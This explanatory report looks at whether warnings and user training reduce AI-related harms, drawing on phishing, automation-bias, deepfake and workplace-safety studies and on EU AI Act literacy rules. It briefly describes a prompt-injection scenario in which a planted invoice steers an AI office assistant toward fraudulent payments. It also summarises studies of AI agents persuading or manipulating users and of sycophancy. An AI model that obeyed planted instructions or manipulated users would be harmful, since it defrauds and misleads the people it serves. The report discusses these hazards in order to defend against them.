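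Michigan State University (2026) describes the two researchers' article as a commentary, so it offers reasons to expect harm but doesn't measure it. Its firmest point is that evidence is lacking for the seemingly intuitive idea that reminders prevent attachment. The Independent quotes Laestadius as saying that "the evidence does not currently support this idea". Both researchers want studies of how best to word and deliver the reminders. WUWM (2026), Milwaukee's public radio station, reports Laestadius's concern that periodic reminders could harm users' mental health.

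The objection applies less to California's rule for chatbots that people could mistake for humans, because a notice can correct that mistake. A lonely teenager who already knows the companion is software needs something else, such as company or help. The three-hour rule also misses many heavy users. A teenager who chats for two hours every evening spends 14 hours a week with a companion without the law ever requiring a reminder. By contrast, Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors did not depend on how they responded to a message.

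### Why a warning does not excuse a bad design

US product liability law, which decides when a manufacturer must pay for injuries, includes a principle much like the hierarchy of controls. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential 1998 summary of the law, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Its commentary adds that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. It gives reasons similar to the failures described in C-HIP, namely that a warning may not reach users and that they may be inattentive or lack the motivation to follow it.

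The Institute's previous summary, published in 1965, had let sellers assume that people would read and heed a warning. Under the newer principle, a carmaker could not defend a fully reclining seat just by pointing to the owner's manual if an interlock would have been a reasonable alternative. States differ in how closely they follow the Restatement. The person suing usually has to show that a better design was practical.

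The law is less settled on whether a chatbot is a product at all. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims over the death of the 14-year-old Character.AI user to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in its conversations. Under that distinction, a missing age check could be a design defect, while the words of a particular reply might not be. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

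Character.AI displayed a notice telling users that everything its characters said was made up. If courts apply the Restatement's principle to chatbots, such a notice could help a company's defence, but it would not rebut the claim that a safer design was available.

### When a warning is the right choice

Warnings have some advantages over higher-level controls. A developer can add one within hours of discovering a hazard, while a redesign may take months. A warning also leaves the decision with the person who knows the circumstances. The hospital drug block delayed treatment for four patients who needed it, whereas a warning would have let their doctors go ahead.

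*Don't look here*, an article from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, says that warnings are relatively easy to mandate and work best when a product is likely to cause serious harm that people don't know about. Prompt injection fits this description in an office where nobody has heard of it. A message saying "This invoice asks for payment to a new account. Phone the supplier." would tell the bookkeeper what to do and why. It would also appear rarely enough to stand out.

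Even a small effect can be worthwhile when a warning takes almost no money or effort to add. If a notice leads one user in 100 to check a dangerous answer, it helps 10,000 people out of a million. Warnings do not always have side effects. UNC Hussman's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* describes a meta-analysis that found those two benefits and no sign that the warnings encouraged people to smoke cigarettes instead. However, changing people's interest and intentions is not the same as getting them to quit, as the alcohol labels show.

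A warning can also lead manufacturers to change the product. Mexico requires warning labels on packaged foods that exceed limits for ingredients such as salt and sugar. *Product reformulation in non-alcoholic beverages and foods* found that the share of breads and other cereals with excess sodium fell from 93% before the labels to about 30% afterwards. Even shoppers who never read the labels get less salt. A label showing how often each chatbot gets medical questions wrong might similarly push developers to reduce those errors, but a standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes does not, because every competitor can display the same notice.

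## Training users and professionals

Unlike a warning, a course can teach a skill, such as tracing a quotation back to the court judgment it supposedly comes from. But people may not need that skill until months later, and may not use it when they do. The Delaware law firm that filed fabricated quotations had trained many of its staff.

Suppose the bookkeeper who oversees the AI office assistant's payments takes a course on prompt injection. Afterwards they can explain the attack, which is a gain in knowledge. In an exercise a month later, they spot a planted invoice, which is a change in behaviour, at least under test. The firm wants to lose less money to fraud, but knowledge can improve without changing behaviour, and behaviour can change without reducing losses. A reduction in losses is the hardest of the three to measure, because a small firm might go years without an attack whether or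 not anyone had taken a course.

### Counting injuries instead of quiz scores

Workplace safety has the same measurement problem. Researchers often judge safety education by changes in workers' knowledge, attitudes or behaviour, and assume that fewer injuries will follow. *In Search of Concrete Outcomes* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2020) included only studies that counted injuries, and found 35 in nearly two decades of research across every industry.

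Seventeen of the 35 studies reported a statistically significant fall in injuries, including four of the eight randomised trials. But many of the successful programmes did more than teach. In one trial, swimming pool staff who had lessons about sunburn averaged 1.42 sunburns, compared with 2.07 in the control group. Their programme also included engineering measures and protective equipment, so the difference can't be attributed to the lessons alone. The studies were also weak. Fourteen had no comparison group, and Li and colleagues rated none of the randomised trials at low risk of bias.

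The evidence for courses on their own was weaker. US carpenters who had taken a 10-hour or 30-hour safety course had a 13% lower injury rate than those who hadn't, but the difference could be due to chance. The data are also consistent with a reduction of more than a quarter, so the courses may have been worth taking. This agrees with the larger review by Dyreborg and colleagues, in which training did little unless employers combined it with other measures.

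No study of AI training discussed below measured harm. They counted clicks, test answers or choices in an experiment.

### Lectures and practice

The best comparison of teaching methods in Li and colleagues' review is a trial in 60 Chinese factories. In 30 of them, some workers inspected their own workplace for hazards and then discussed what they could do about them. Other workers in the same factories only heard lectures, as did all the participants in the other 30 factories. Over the following year, compared with the workers who did the inspections, the odds of injury were 78% higher for the lectured workers in the same factories and 77% higher for those in the other factories.

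The benefit seems to have come mainly from what the trained workers did themselves, because workers who had only attended the lecture did equally badly in both sets of factories. If the benefit had come mainly from managers fixing machines after inspections, the lectured workers nearby would have been protected too.

The rest of the review gives weaker support for the same conclusion. Most of the successful programmes in manufacturing combined several measures or went beyond lectures. Five of the eight construction programmes relied almost entirely on lectures, and none of those five clearly reduced injuries. The one construction programme that did combined lessons with safety bonuses and a publicity campaign. But building sites differ from factories in many other ways, so teaching methods may not be the main reason the results differed between the two industries.

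### Ten fake emails

The nearest parallel in computer security is phishing training, which teaches people to spot emails from attackers trying to trick them into clicking a link or giving away a password. As with a chatbot's mistakes, people have to notice a rare bad message among many good ones while they are busy with something else.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The hospital system randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Every month for eight months, each employee received one simulated phishing email from a set of ten. In four of the groups, employees who clicked the link saw a training page with either general advice or advice about that particular email, presented as either static text or an interactive exercise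 with questions. Those in the fifth group, the control, saw an ordinary error message.

Training reduced the average failure rate by 1.7 percentage points, from just under 14% to about 12%. The choice of email had a much larger effect. Only 1.8% of employees clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. On the vacation email, the control group failed 31.0% of the time and the trained groups between 29.9% and 32.0%. By the eighth month, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once, and an attacker may need only one employee to click.

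Most employees hardly looked at the training.

| Training page | Closed at once | Median time | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, static | 39.7% | 7 seconds | 32.6% |
| General, interactive | 51.3% | 0 seconds | 15.6% |
| About that email, static | 37.3% | 10 seconds | 24.2% |
| About that email, interactive | 44.3% | 6 seconds | 23.5% |

Only people who clicked saw the page, and by the end about 57% of those in the training groups had done so. The 1.7-point difference therefore measures what an organisation gains from running such a programme, but is weak evidence of what someone would gain from studying the lesson. Even this small benefit may have come from learning that the email was a test. In an earlier experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, employees who received training did no better than those who only received an email warning of the consequences of failing again.

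Counting everyone assigned to training, the format made almost no difference, and all four groups had average failure rates of about 12%. Among people given interactive training, those who completed a session had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who hadn't. Completing a session with static pages showed no such benefit, and each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing.

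Ho and colleagues think the interactive lessons may have taught something. They argue that if diligent people just finish more lessons and click on fewer links, those who finished the static lessons should have done better too. But people had to answer every question to finish an interactive lesson and only had to scroll to a button to finish a static one, so finishing an interactive lesson may have been a better sign that someone was already careful. The factory trial is stronger evidence for practice, because the researchers decided who got it.

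### Doctors trained to question ChatGPT

Professionals who volunteer for a long course are a different audience from hospital staff who close a web page. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. It had to include hands-on practice, according to the trial registration reproduced in DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

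Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

| Measure | Unchanged advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference |
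|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3–19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0–26.6) |

The average covers all six cases, including three in which both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the physicians who received flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on each case with a planted error.

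The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not remove automation bias. It can't show whether the training reduced the bias, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30, which would mean the course cut the loss by more than half. Measuring the effect of training would require a trial with both trained and untrained physicians, in which some of each group received sound advice and the rest received flawed advice.

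An earlier trial by the same team, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, found that trained physicians with access to a language model scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Some of them must have rejected good advice or failed to ask for it, so teaching doctors only to be more suspicious of the model could make their diagnoses worse.

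The team then tested a change to the product in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, again all trained in AI, and again with errors in half of the cases. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on three other language models' judgments of the advice. This group scored 7.6 points higher (1.4–13.9). The displays that Villavicencio and colleagues tested had no such benefit, perhaps because they relied on the AI's own unreliable estimates of its uncertainty. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to catch than the mistakes a model makes by itself. Still, the result suggests that better design can help even after training.

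### Trained and untrained users compared

A few recent experiments have a less trained comparison group, and some found that training helped. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school a two-hour workshop. The pupils learned why language models make mistakes and practised judging a prompt, evaluating the answer and deciding whether to ask again. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts that were sometimes too vague.

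The 76 trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the vague prompts, compared with 66.7% for the 40 pupils who had not attended the workshop. After accepting one, the trained pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the untrained pupils. Their final scores were only slightly better, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. The school timetable determined which classes got the workshop, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start. Even so, the workshop seems to have taught pupils a habit they could use on unfamiliar problems. Clerc and colleagues didn't test whether pupils would check facts against another source.

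*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutorial in which people act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose the reply that would earn the higher reward. Some examples show how a model can flatter or manipulate. The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults to the tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. An AI agent then tried to get them to donate to a charity, hand over money for no particular reason, or book a hotel it was promoting.

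The tutorial reduced the odds that the agent would succeed by 42%, though plausible effects range from 4% to 65%. It made people somewhat harder to persuade in all three situations, including the one with the real charity. Among those who paid, the tutorial group gave more on average to the charity and less to the agent that only wanted money, which suggests they could partly tell the two apart. But these subgroups are small, and everyone met the agent soon after the tutorial.

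Other results are less encouraging. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Sixty adults ranked items for survival scenarios, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and then revised them. Between rounds, everyone watched a short introduction to AI and sycophancy. Half then learned general prompting tips, while the rest learned to leave their own assumptions out of the prompt and to ask for criticism and evidence.

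Users who learn to ask better questions can still get answers shaped by their own mistakes. With the second group, the AI became much less likely to put a user's wrong choices in the same positions as the user had. But it still repeated about as many of them, and the final rankings were no more accurate than the other group's.

### Suspicion is easier to teach than judgement

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) found a side effect of training. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school students to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The students then decided whether to follow ChatGPT's advice on eight maths puzzles. The advice was wrong on four of them.

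| Mistake | Short introduction | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected correct advice | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Only the increase in the second row was statistically significant. The longer text made students more suspicious of ChatGPT but did not make them much better at judging when suspicion was warranted.

Whether the longer text reduces mistakes overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. If p is the share of advice that is wrong, then per piece of advice the text prevents about 0.072 × p cases of following wrong advice and causes about 0.177 × (1 − p) cases of rejecting correct advice. It reduces the total only if p is above roughly 0.71, and few people would keep using a chatbot that was wrong that often. These figures are rough because there were so few students, and people who reject correct advice often lose only the time it takes to work out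 the answer. In an earlier experiment that Puppart and Aru cite, which didn't use a language model, a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake.

Two image-classification experiments support the concern about suspicion. Participants received AI advice that became worse over time, and encouraging them to distrust it tended to lower their performance, according to TRR 318's *Study published: Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*. A course that only teaches people that AI makes mistakes therefore leaves out the harder skill of judging particular answers. Clerc and colleagues' pupils practised on particular answers and learned what to do when one was inadequate, which is probably why their training worked better.

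### Confidence without accuracy

People who know more about AI don't necessarily know how well they use it. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 law school admission problems. They scored three points higher than people who had taken the test without AI, but overestimated their own scores by four points. Their actual average score was about 13, according to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*. Participants with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately.

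One of the researchers says in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy "brings more overconfidence". The study can't establish that literacy causes overconfidence, because nobody received training. It compared people by how they rated their own knowledge of AI, and those who overrate their knowledge may also overrate their performance. The more useful finding may be that most participants rarely asked the chatbot more than once about each problem.

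Other studies also found that people's self-assessments didn't match their performance. Puppart and Aru's students felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT after the longer text, but they used its advice no better. Among the French pupils, self-ratings were practically unrelated to test scores. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI and then a case to diagnose. AI made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate, and both groups rated it as more influential than the other students did. Students in these two groups could tell that AI had changed their minds, but apparently couldn't tell whether it had made them more accurate.

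Surveys that connect AI literacy with reliance are harder to interpret. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* reports that people with higher AI literacy checked answers more. Literacy had no clear link with harmful overreliance once the researchers accounted for checking and similar habits. One would expect this if literacy helps only by getting people to check. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that literacy predicts how students rely on AI, but not how much. *Addicted to AI?*, a study of trainee teachers, found that impulsiveness was the strongest driver of dependence on AI. It recommends teaching self-regulation along with AI literacy, because lessons about AI alone might make students more confident users without making them less dependent.

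A firm that ends its AI course by asking staff how prepared they feel will learn little about how well they can judge AI answers. It would learn much more by giving them ten answers to judge, some of them wrong, and counting both the wrong answers they accept and the good ones they reject.

### Why training fades

In studies that Ho and colleagues reviewed, people scored better on security quizzes right after training but returned to their old level within four or five months. In one study the improvement disappeared after a month. At UC San Diego Health, employees who had completed the annual security course in the past month clicked on about as many fake emails as those who were overdue for it, so the course may not have helped even at first.

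Some effects last. After a campaign of lessons and publicity in 237 Italian metalware factories, eye injuries fell by 23% relative to other industries in the first four years, and by 42% after nine to eleven years. However, the factories may have bought better goggles or machines in the meantime, and Li and colleagues rated every study of this design that they could assess as having a serious risk of bias or worse. A lasting effect is easier to explain when the whole workplace changes its habits, because new workers can then copy experienced ones.

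People trained to catch AI errors may get little practice at work, where errors may be weeks apart, while a course can plant one in every second answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. Years of practice protected the experts more than any short course could, yet they still got more than half of those cases wrong.

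Chatbots also write wrong answers as smoothly as right ones. People normally slow down when something feels difficult. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports that instant, fluent answers weaken that signal, especially for novices. Fluency could plausibly increase automation bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

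Time pressure makes it harder for people to apply even the lessons they remember. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 12.5 minutes per case and no patients waiting. The trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists fatigue during long shifts as a reason doctors may accept AI advice uncritically. An editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* predicts that time pressure will make such errors worse.

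Staff turnover reduces the share of employees who are trained, even if nobody forgets anything. If a fifth of a firm's employees leave and are replaced each year and the firm runs its course only once, then after two years 64% of the staff will have taken it. Repeating the course helps, but not everyone takes it on time. In a study at UC San Diego Health, which requires its security course every year, about 16% of employees were overdue in an average month.

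AI products change faster than courses do. Puppart and Aru chose puzzles that ChatGPT got wrong in 2024, and current models would probably solve them, so a lesson built on those examples would now teach students to doubt the wrong things. Lawyers can also learn to check for the wrong errors. Most of the errors in the California brief were false quotations. A lawyer who had learned only to check that each cited case exists would have missed them, because catching them requires opening the case and looking for the quoted words.

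## Where user education belongs

A lesson about the mistakes of this year's chatbots may be out of date next year, but some lessons last much longer. A family that agrees to hang up and call back whenever a relative phones for money doesn't need a new rule each time voice cloning improves.

Education can be the right control when nobody upstream can remove the hazard, when only the user knows what makes an answer dangerous, when another control needs a skilled operator, or when people have a right to know what hazards they face. The most useful people to educate are often buyers, managers, engineers and inspectors, because they can use what they learn to change the system for everyone else.

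### A cloned voice on the phone

Suppose a criminal copies a young man's voice from an online video and phones his grandmother. The voice says he has been in a car accident, needs $5,000 tonight and doesn't want his parents to know. She isn't using an AI product, so no developer can show her a warning or change her settings.

Other companies can still reduce the risk. A voice-cloning service can require proof that the speaker agreed to be cloned, and a bank can hold large payments to new recipients for a day. But a criminal can download software that doesn't require it, and can tell the victim to send gift cards instead of a bank transfer. The bank should still add the delay, and education can deal with the calls that get around it.

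If a caller sounds like her grandson, it is better for a grandmother to hang up and phone him on the number she already has, which works however good the imitation is. Listening for a robotic tone is poor advice because it stops working as the software improves. Calling back depends on a frightened person deciding to do it, so the family should agree on the rule in advance and perhaps rehearse it.

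### Learning to see fakes

Researchers have tested whether people can learn to spot AI fakes, but the following trials used images, so they are only an indirect guide to phone calls. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, first measured how well people did without training. Two groups with ordinary face recognition skills identified only 30% and 31% of the AI faces as fake, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. "Super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, identified 41%.

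Other participants first took a five-minute lesson, in which they learned about flaws in AI faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and then judged ten faces with feedback. They did significantly better than untrained people, and super-recognisers benefited about as much as everyone else. Earlier results were mixed. In one study that Gray and colleagues review, accuracy was around 60% after each of three kinds of training and 51% without training, a difference that could have been due to chance.

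*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. The lessons were written tips, tips with example pictures, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how AI generates images. Participants then judged 15 images. The lessons improved their ability to recognise fakes by up to 13 percentage points, and participants continued to trust real images.

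That second result matters because most images people see are still real. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 pictures are fake. A 13-point improvement would catch about three more fakes, but if the lesson also made people reject real pictures three percentage points more often, they would wrongly doubt about 29 more real ones. In a trial with 184 people, *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* found that a short session raised overall accuracy by 2.79 points compared with a control group, but seemed to make people worse at recognising real faces.

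Visual clues also go out of date. According to *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, people could not reliably spot ChatGPT's fake images of faces they knew, even though the researchers did not let them use mobile phones, so that they could see the images properly.

### Checking sources and recognising tricks

Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar website to find out what other sources say about it. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested six 50-minute lessons on it in US high school government classes (*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, 2022). The 271 students who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging whether online content was credible than 228 students in ordinary classes. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning them at random, so other differences may have contributed.

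Another approach, called inoculation or prebunking, shows people a manipulation technique before they meet it in real life. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices, and ran some of them as advertisements on YouTube (*Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media*, 2022). Viewers who answered a test question within a day were about 5% better at recognising the technique. The effect is small, but an advertisement can reach millions of people cheaply. However, recognising a technique in a quiz is easier than resisting it when a relative seems to be in trouble.

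The effect of user education may not last without practice. In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) had people play either a game about misinformation techniques or Tetris. When the researchers tested players regularly, the misinformation game's benefit lasted at least three months. In a second experiment without regular tests, the benefit was no longer statistically significant after two months. The tests probably helped people remember.

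Reminders may prolong the effect of lessons about scams. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, found that short online lessons made people less susceptible to fraudulent investment offers. The effect lasted at least three months, and seemed to last six if people received a reminder halfway through.

None of these studies measured money lost to cloned voices, but they do suggest what to teach. Scammers press people to act quickly and keep a secret whether the voice is real or fake, so lessons about these tactics should carry over to new technology better than lessons about spotting fakes by their hairlines. Geissler and colleagues object that checking sources takes too much time and effort for everyday use. That objection is fair when someone is scrolling through hundreds of pictures, but not when they are about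 to send $5,000 to a stranger.

### Facts that only the user knows

A man asks a chatbot what to take for a sore back, and it suggests ibuprofen. Ibuprofen is reasonable for many adults, but he takes warfarin, and the combination can cause serious bleeding. A filter that checks the chatbot's answer would pass it, because the danger comes from the warfarin, which he didn't mention.

The developer can have the chatbot ask which other medicines he takes. That is probably better than a course, because the question comes at the right moment. But he may leave out a herbal remedy because he doesn't think of it as medicine, or a drug whose name he has forgotten. The pharmacist who gives him warfarin could teach him to mention it whenever he asks anyone about medicines, including a chatbot. This lesson takes a minute and goes only to people who need it.

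Developers sometimes lack facts about the place where their system will be used. For example, the developer of a smart ventilation system may not know how humid a customer's factory is. The person buying the system for the factory knows this and can ask for a test in local conditions before anyone has to work there.

### Controls that need a skilled operator

Training can also stop people from defeating a control that works. Sadowski warns that workers may override a smart ventilation system when it does something unexpected, even though it is protecting them. For example, the fans might speed up to clear fumes that nobody can smell, and somebody who feels a draught might turn them down. Explaining the system's behaviour to staff would help, as would a display that reads "clearing fumes", which new staff could understand without training.

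An operator can't make up for a system that doesn't report its failures. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine an experienced forklift driver who has trained on a vehicle with AI emergency braking. A colleague steps out from behind boxes, the system doesn't recognise the colleague as a person, and the brake doesn't engage. The driver gets no explanation, and the vehicle keeps no record that could show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

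Drivers who see an automatic brake work day after day will probably come to rely on it, even if their employer teaches them never to, just as chatbot users learn to ignore a disclaimer. Training makes most sense when operators can see that something is wrong and have the time and authority to act.

*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), from the think tank Interface, proposes three levels of training matched to people's jobs. Everyone in an organisation learns the basic risks and whom to tell about a problem. People who use AI in their jobs also learn the limits of their system and how to check its output. Those who oversee high-risk systems learn to recognise malfunctions and when to override the system. Their employer assesses their competence at least once a year or whenever the system changes.

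The framework seems sensible, but it includes a competence assessment only at the top level. For the other two levels, the main evidence is a record that the training took place. Such a record may mean little, as with the hospital staff who closed their phishing lesson after a few seconds.

### A right to know

People may be entitled to information even if it doesn't make them safer. When an algorithm sets a warehouse worker's pace, the worker can't slow it down by understanding the algorithm. But knowing that the algorithm exists, what data it collects and who can change it lets the worker complain to the right person, ask a union for help or look for another job.

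Howard and Schulte's *Exploring Approaches to Keep an AI-Enabled Workplace Safe for Workers* lists autonomy and privacy among the principles of ethical AI at work, meaning that workers should be able to make their own decisions and know how their employer uses their personal data. *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026), from the Canadian research institute IWH, adds that workers should learn why an employer is introducing a system, how it affects their safety and how to raise concerns.

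Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act makes part of this a duty. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. The German employers' confederation BDA wanted this duty removed. Its paper *AI at work* (2026) argues that an older EU directive and national labour laws already require employers to inform workers. The 2026 amendments kept the duty, but like the other high-risk rules, it does not apply yet.

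This kind of education should be judged by whether workers can explain afterwards what the system does to them and what they can do about it, rather than by injury statistics. For the same reason, an employer who has told workers about a hazard has met only the duty to tell them, and still has to deal with the hazard.

### Teaching the people who choose

Training a buyer may have to work only once, when the firm signs the contract, whereas user training has to work every time the user meets the hazard.

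Suppose each of a firm's 500 employees has a 2% chance per year of letting an AI assistant make a fraudulent payment. The firm can then expect ten such payments a year. A course that halves the risk would reduce this to five at first, but the number would rise as people forget or leave. If one well-informed buyer insists on a payment limit that stops 90% of the frauds, the firm can expect one a year, and the limit works even if employees forget their training. An uninformed buyer is dangerous because one bad decision exposes all 500 employees.

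Sadowski thinks that educating workers and buyers can have more impact than inspections alone, because vendors respond to what buyers ask for. If buyers ask what a vendor has done to make its AI safe for workers, the vendor may consider safety in its designs without waiting for a new law. Even an inspector can have an immediate impact just by asking where a company uses AI and whether anyone has thought about its effects on health. Sadowski and Howard (2025), in *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace*, point out that safety professionals already work in every industry and could do this as part of their existing inspections and teaching.

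This argument is plausible, but Sadowski offers no measurements of how often vendors change a product because buyers ask. A hospital chain that spends millions has much more influence than a small firm with ten chatbot subscriptions. Small firms can still choose between products, or ask through a trade association. Questions work better when the answers are easy to check. "Can we remove its access to payments?" and "What happens if nobody answers an alert?" are harder to evade than "Is it safe?", which a vendor can answer with a brochure.

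Asking good questions takes skills that many safety professionals don't have. Howard and Schulte write that employers, workers and safety staff may need to know some computer science to manage AI risks effectively. They also think learning enough to verify independently that a system is safe would be a heavy burden. If developers make AI systems easier to explain, safety staff will need less of this knowledge.

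Howard and Schulte therefore describe other options. Safety staff could evaluate systems together with developers, or employers could use independent audits, certification and structured evidence that a system is safe. These options also depend partly on education. Howard and Schulte note that certification will succeed only if customers demand it or governments require it, and customers who don't know what can go wrong have little reason to demand it. Even a certified system may have faults that appear only in use, so someone at the workplace still has to recognise them.

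It may be enough for a safety officer to know that a system can fail on people or conditions missing from its training data, and to design a test for that, without learning to build a neural network. IWH recommends involving safety professionals and workers while developers are still training and testing a system. They can help identify unsafe behaviour and test situations where a wrong answer could injure someone. For example, a nurse may know that two drugs have nearly identical packaging, which an engineer might never think to test.

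Engineers and managers need a different kind of education. They know the system, or at least its purpose, but may not know that a control people have to remember is weaker than one that works automatically. Safety professionals may need a reminder too, since most of those in the Dutch survey credited training with improving safety and hardly any credited better computer design. IWH's recommendations come from a review of existing literature and guidance. The case for teaching these groups is that their decisions affect many other people, but nobody seems to have tested whether teaching them reduces injuries.

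### The EU's duty to teach

The EU made AI education a legal duty for employers in February 2025. Article 4 of the AI Act applied to every company that provided or used AI systems, whatever their risk. Two changes of direction have since been proposed.

| Version | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original law, from 2 February 2025 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, as far as they can, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff |
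| Commission's proposal, 19 November 2025 | The Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to take such measures |
| Amended law, from 27 July 2026 | Providers and deployers, with support from the Commission and member states | Take measures to support the development of staff's AI literacy |

The final text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps an AI literacy duty on companies but states that they don't have to guarantee any individual a particular level of literacy. They must still take into account what their staff already know, where they will use the AI and whom it will affect. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

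Cabral (2025) pointed out that the AI Act sets no specific fine for breaking the original duty, although authorities have other powers. According to the law firm Covington, national authorities were due to start enforcing the duty on 3 August 2026. The softer version replaced it one week earlier, before they could enforce it.

According to the regulation, the change was made because a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and created extra work, especially for small firms. BDA wanted to go further and delete Article 4. It argued that companies already train their staff out of self-interest and under other laws, and that the article created legal uncertainty.

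Opponents argued that companies that choose to use AI should remain responsible for preparing their staff. The EU's data protection authorities, EDPB and EDPS (2026), said that any duty on governments to promote literacy should complement the companies' duty, not replace it. Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* objected that the Commission's proposal would remove a legal basis for workers and unions to demand training. The final text partly restores it.

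The digital rights network EDRi thinks even the final version is harder to enforce. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) warns that officials who don't understand an AI system will be less able to challenge its output when it helps decide who receives welfare or where police patrol. EDRi compares these officials to professionals in safety-critical jobs, who wouldn't be allowed to operate complex systems without training.

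BDA answers that a separate part of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and will remain. But that part has been postponed, and for some systems that public authorities use it won't apply until August 2030. Until then, Article 4, which has been weakened, is one of the few parts of the Act that call for a welfare office to prepare its staff.

The change probably matters less for an accountant who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails. The old wording sounded stronger, but nobody had a good way to measure a "sufficient level". Interface cites a review of AI literacy tests which found that the validated ones were made for students and the general public, and that few had passed more than basic checks. Interface advises against certifying AI literacy until better tests exist, because certificates could become a box-ticking exercise.

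Requiring courses could have the same problem. It would be more useful to require evidence that people who oversee high-risk systems can catch a planted error, and to ask much less of everyone else.

### Who gets the blame, and who is left helpless

Companies can use education to blame users. After an accident, a company can show that the forklift driver took a course and argue that the driver should have known better. Sadowski includes this among the hazards of AI at work, because managers usually know more about a system than workers do and may blame the operator instead of the developers. Tesla's first response to the fatal Autopilot crash similarly stressed the driver's duty to pay attention.

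Ståhl and Romani argue that responsibility should stay with those who design, make and deploy new technology. They also worry about timing. The 2026 amendments took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the machinery law. Meanwhile, an employer can train a driver immediately, so training may look like the solution.

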